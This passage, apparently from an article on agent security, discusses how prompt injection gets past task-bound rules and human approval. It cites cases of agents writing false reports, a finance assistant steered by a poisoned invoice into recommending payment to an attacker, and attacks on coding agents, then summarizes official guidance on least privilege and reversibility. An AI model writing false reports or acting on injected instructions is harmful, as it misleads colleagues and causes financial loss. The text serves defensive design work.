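All 14 attacks that got past the task-bound rules in the real-model tests came from one task, in which the agent wrote a false report about a pressure reading. The user had asked for a report, so the rules permitted writing one. The support agent could fail in the same way by falsely writing in its note that a manager has promised the customer a refund. The note would be on the right ticket and stay internal, but a colleague might act on it.

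A person could catch the false claim only by checking something other than the agent's explanation. Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* describes a scenario from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. A finance assistant reads a poisoned invoice and recommends an urgent payment to an attacker's account, and the manager trusts the explanation and approves it. Tying the approval to the exact account number wouldn't help, because the manager approved the attacker's number.

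Choi and colleagues found the same weakness when they attacked coding agents. They point out that a developer who reviewed the code outside the agent might notice the malicious change, but would then be doing the work they had given the agent. It makes sense to save this kind of review for actions that have serious consequences or are hard to undo.

Approval can also be part of the work itself. In Microsoft's Outlook, the assistant drafts an email, and the user reads and sends it. The user might notice a wrong recipient or a strange request, but may still miss a false fact. However, OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* notes that developers often let coding agents run commands without approval and with the developer's full permissions.

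### What official guidance asks of developers

Guidance issued in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advises organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Each agent should have only the permissions it needs, and organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Summarizing a ticket could qualify if the ticket contains nothing sensitive, but issuing refunds without supervision probably wouldn't.

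The agencies also want organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. In a passage quoted in AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*, they put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. For the support agent, this could mean saving a refund as a draft or delaying it long enough for someone to cancel it.

OWASP's cheat sheet on agent security, as summarized by the developer akulakov, similarly recommends that developers limit permissions, treat outside input as untrusted, validate it before acting, and require approval for dangerous operations. OWASP's *General controls* also calls for levels of oversight and a list of actions an AI system must never take on its own.
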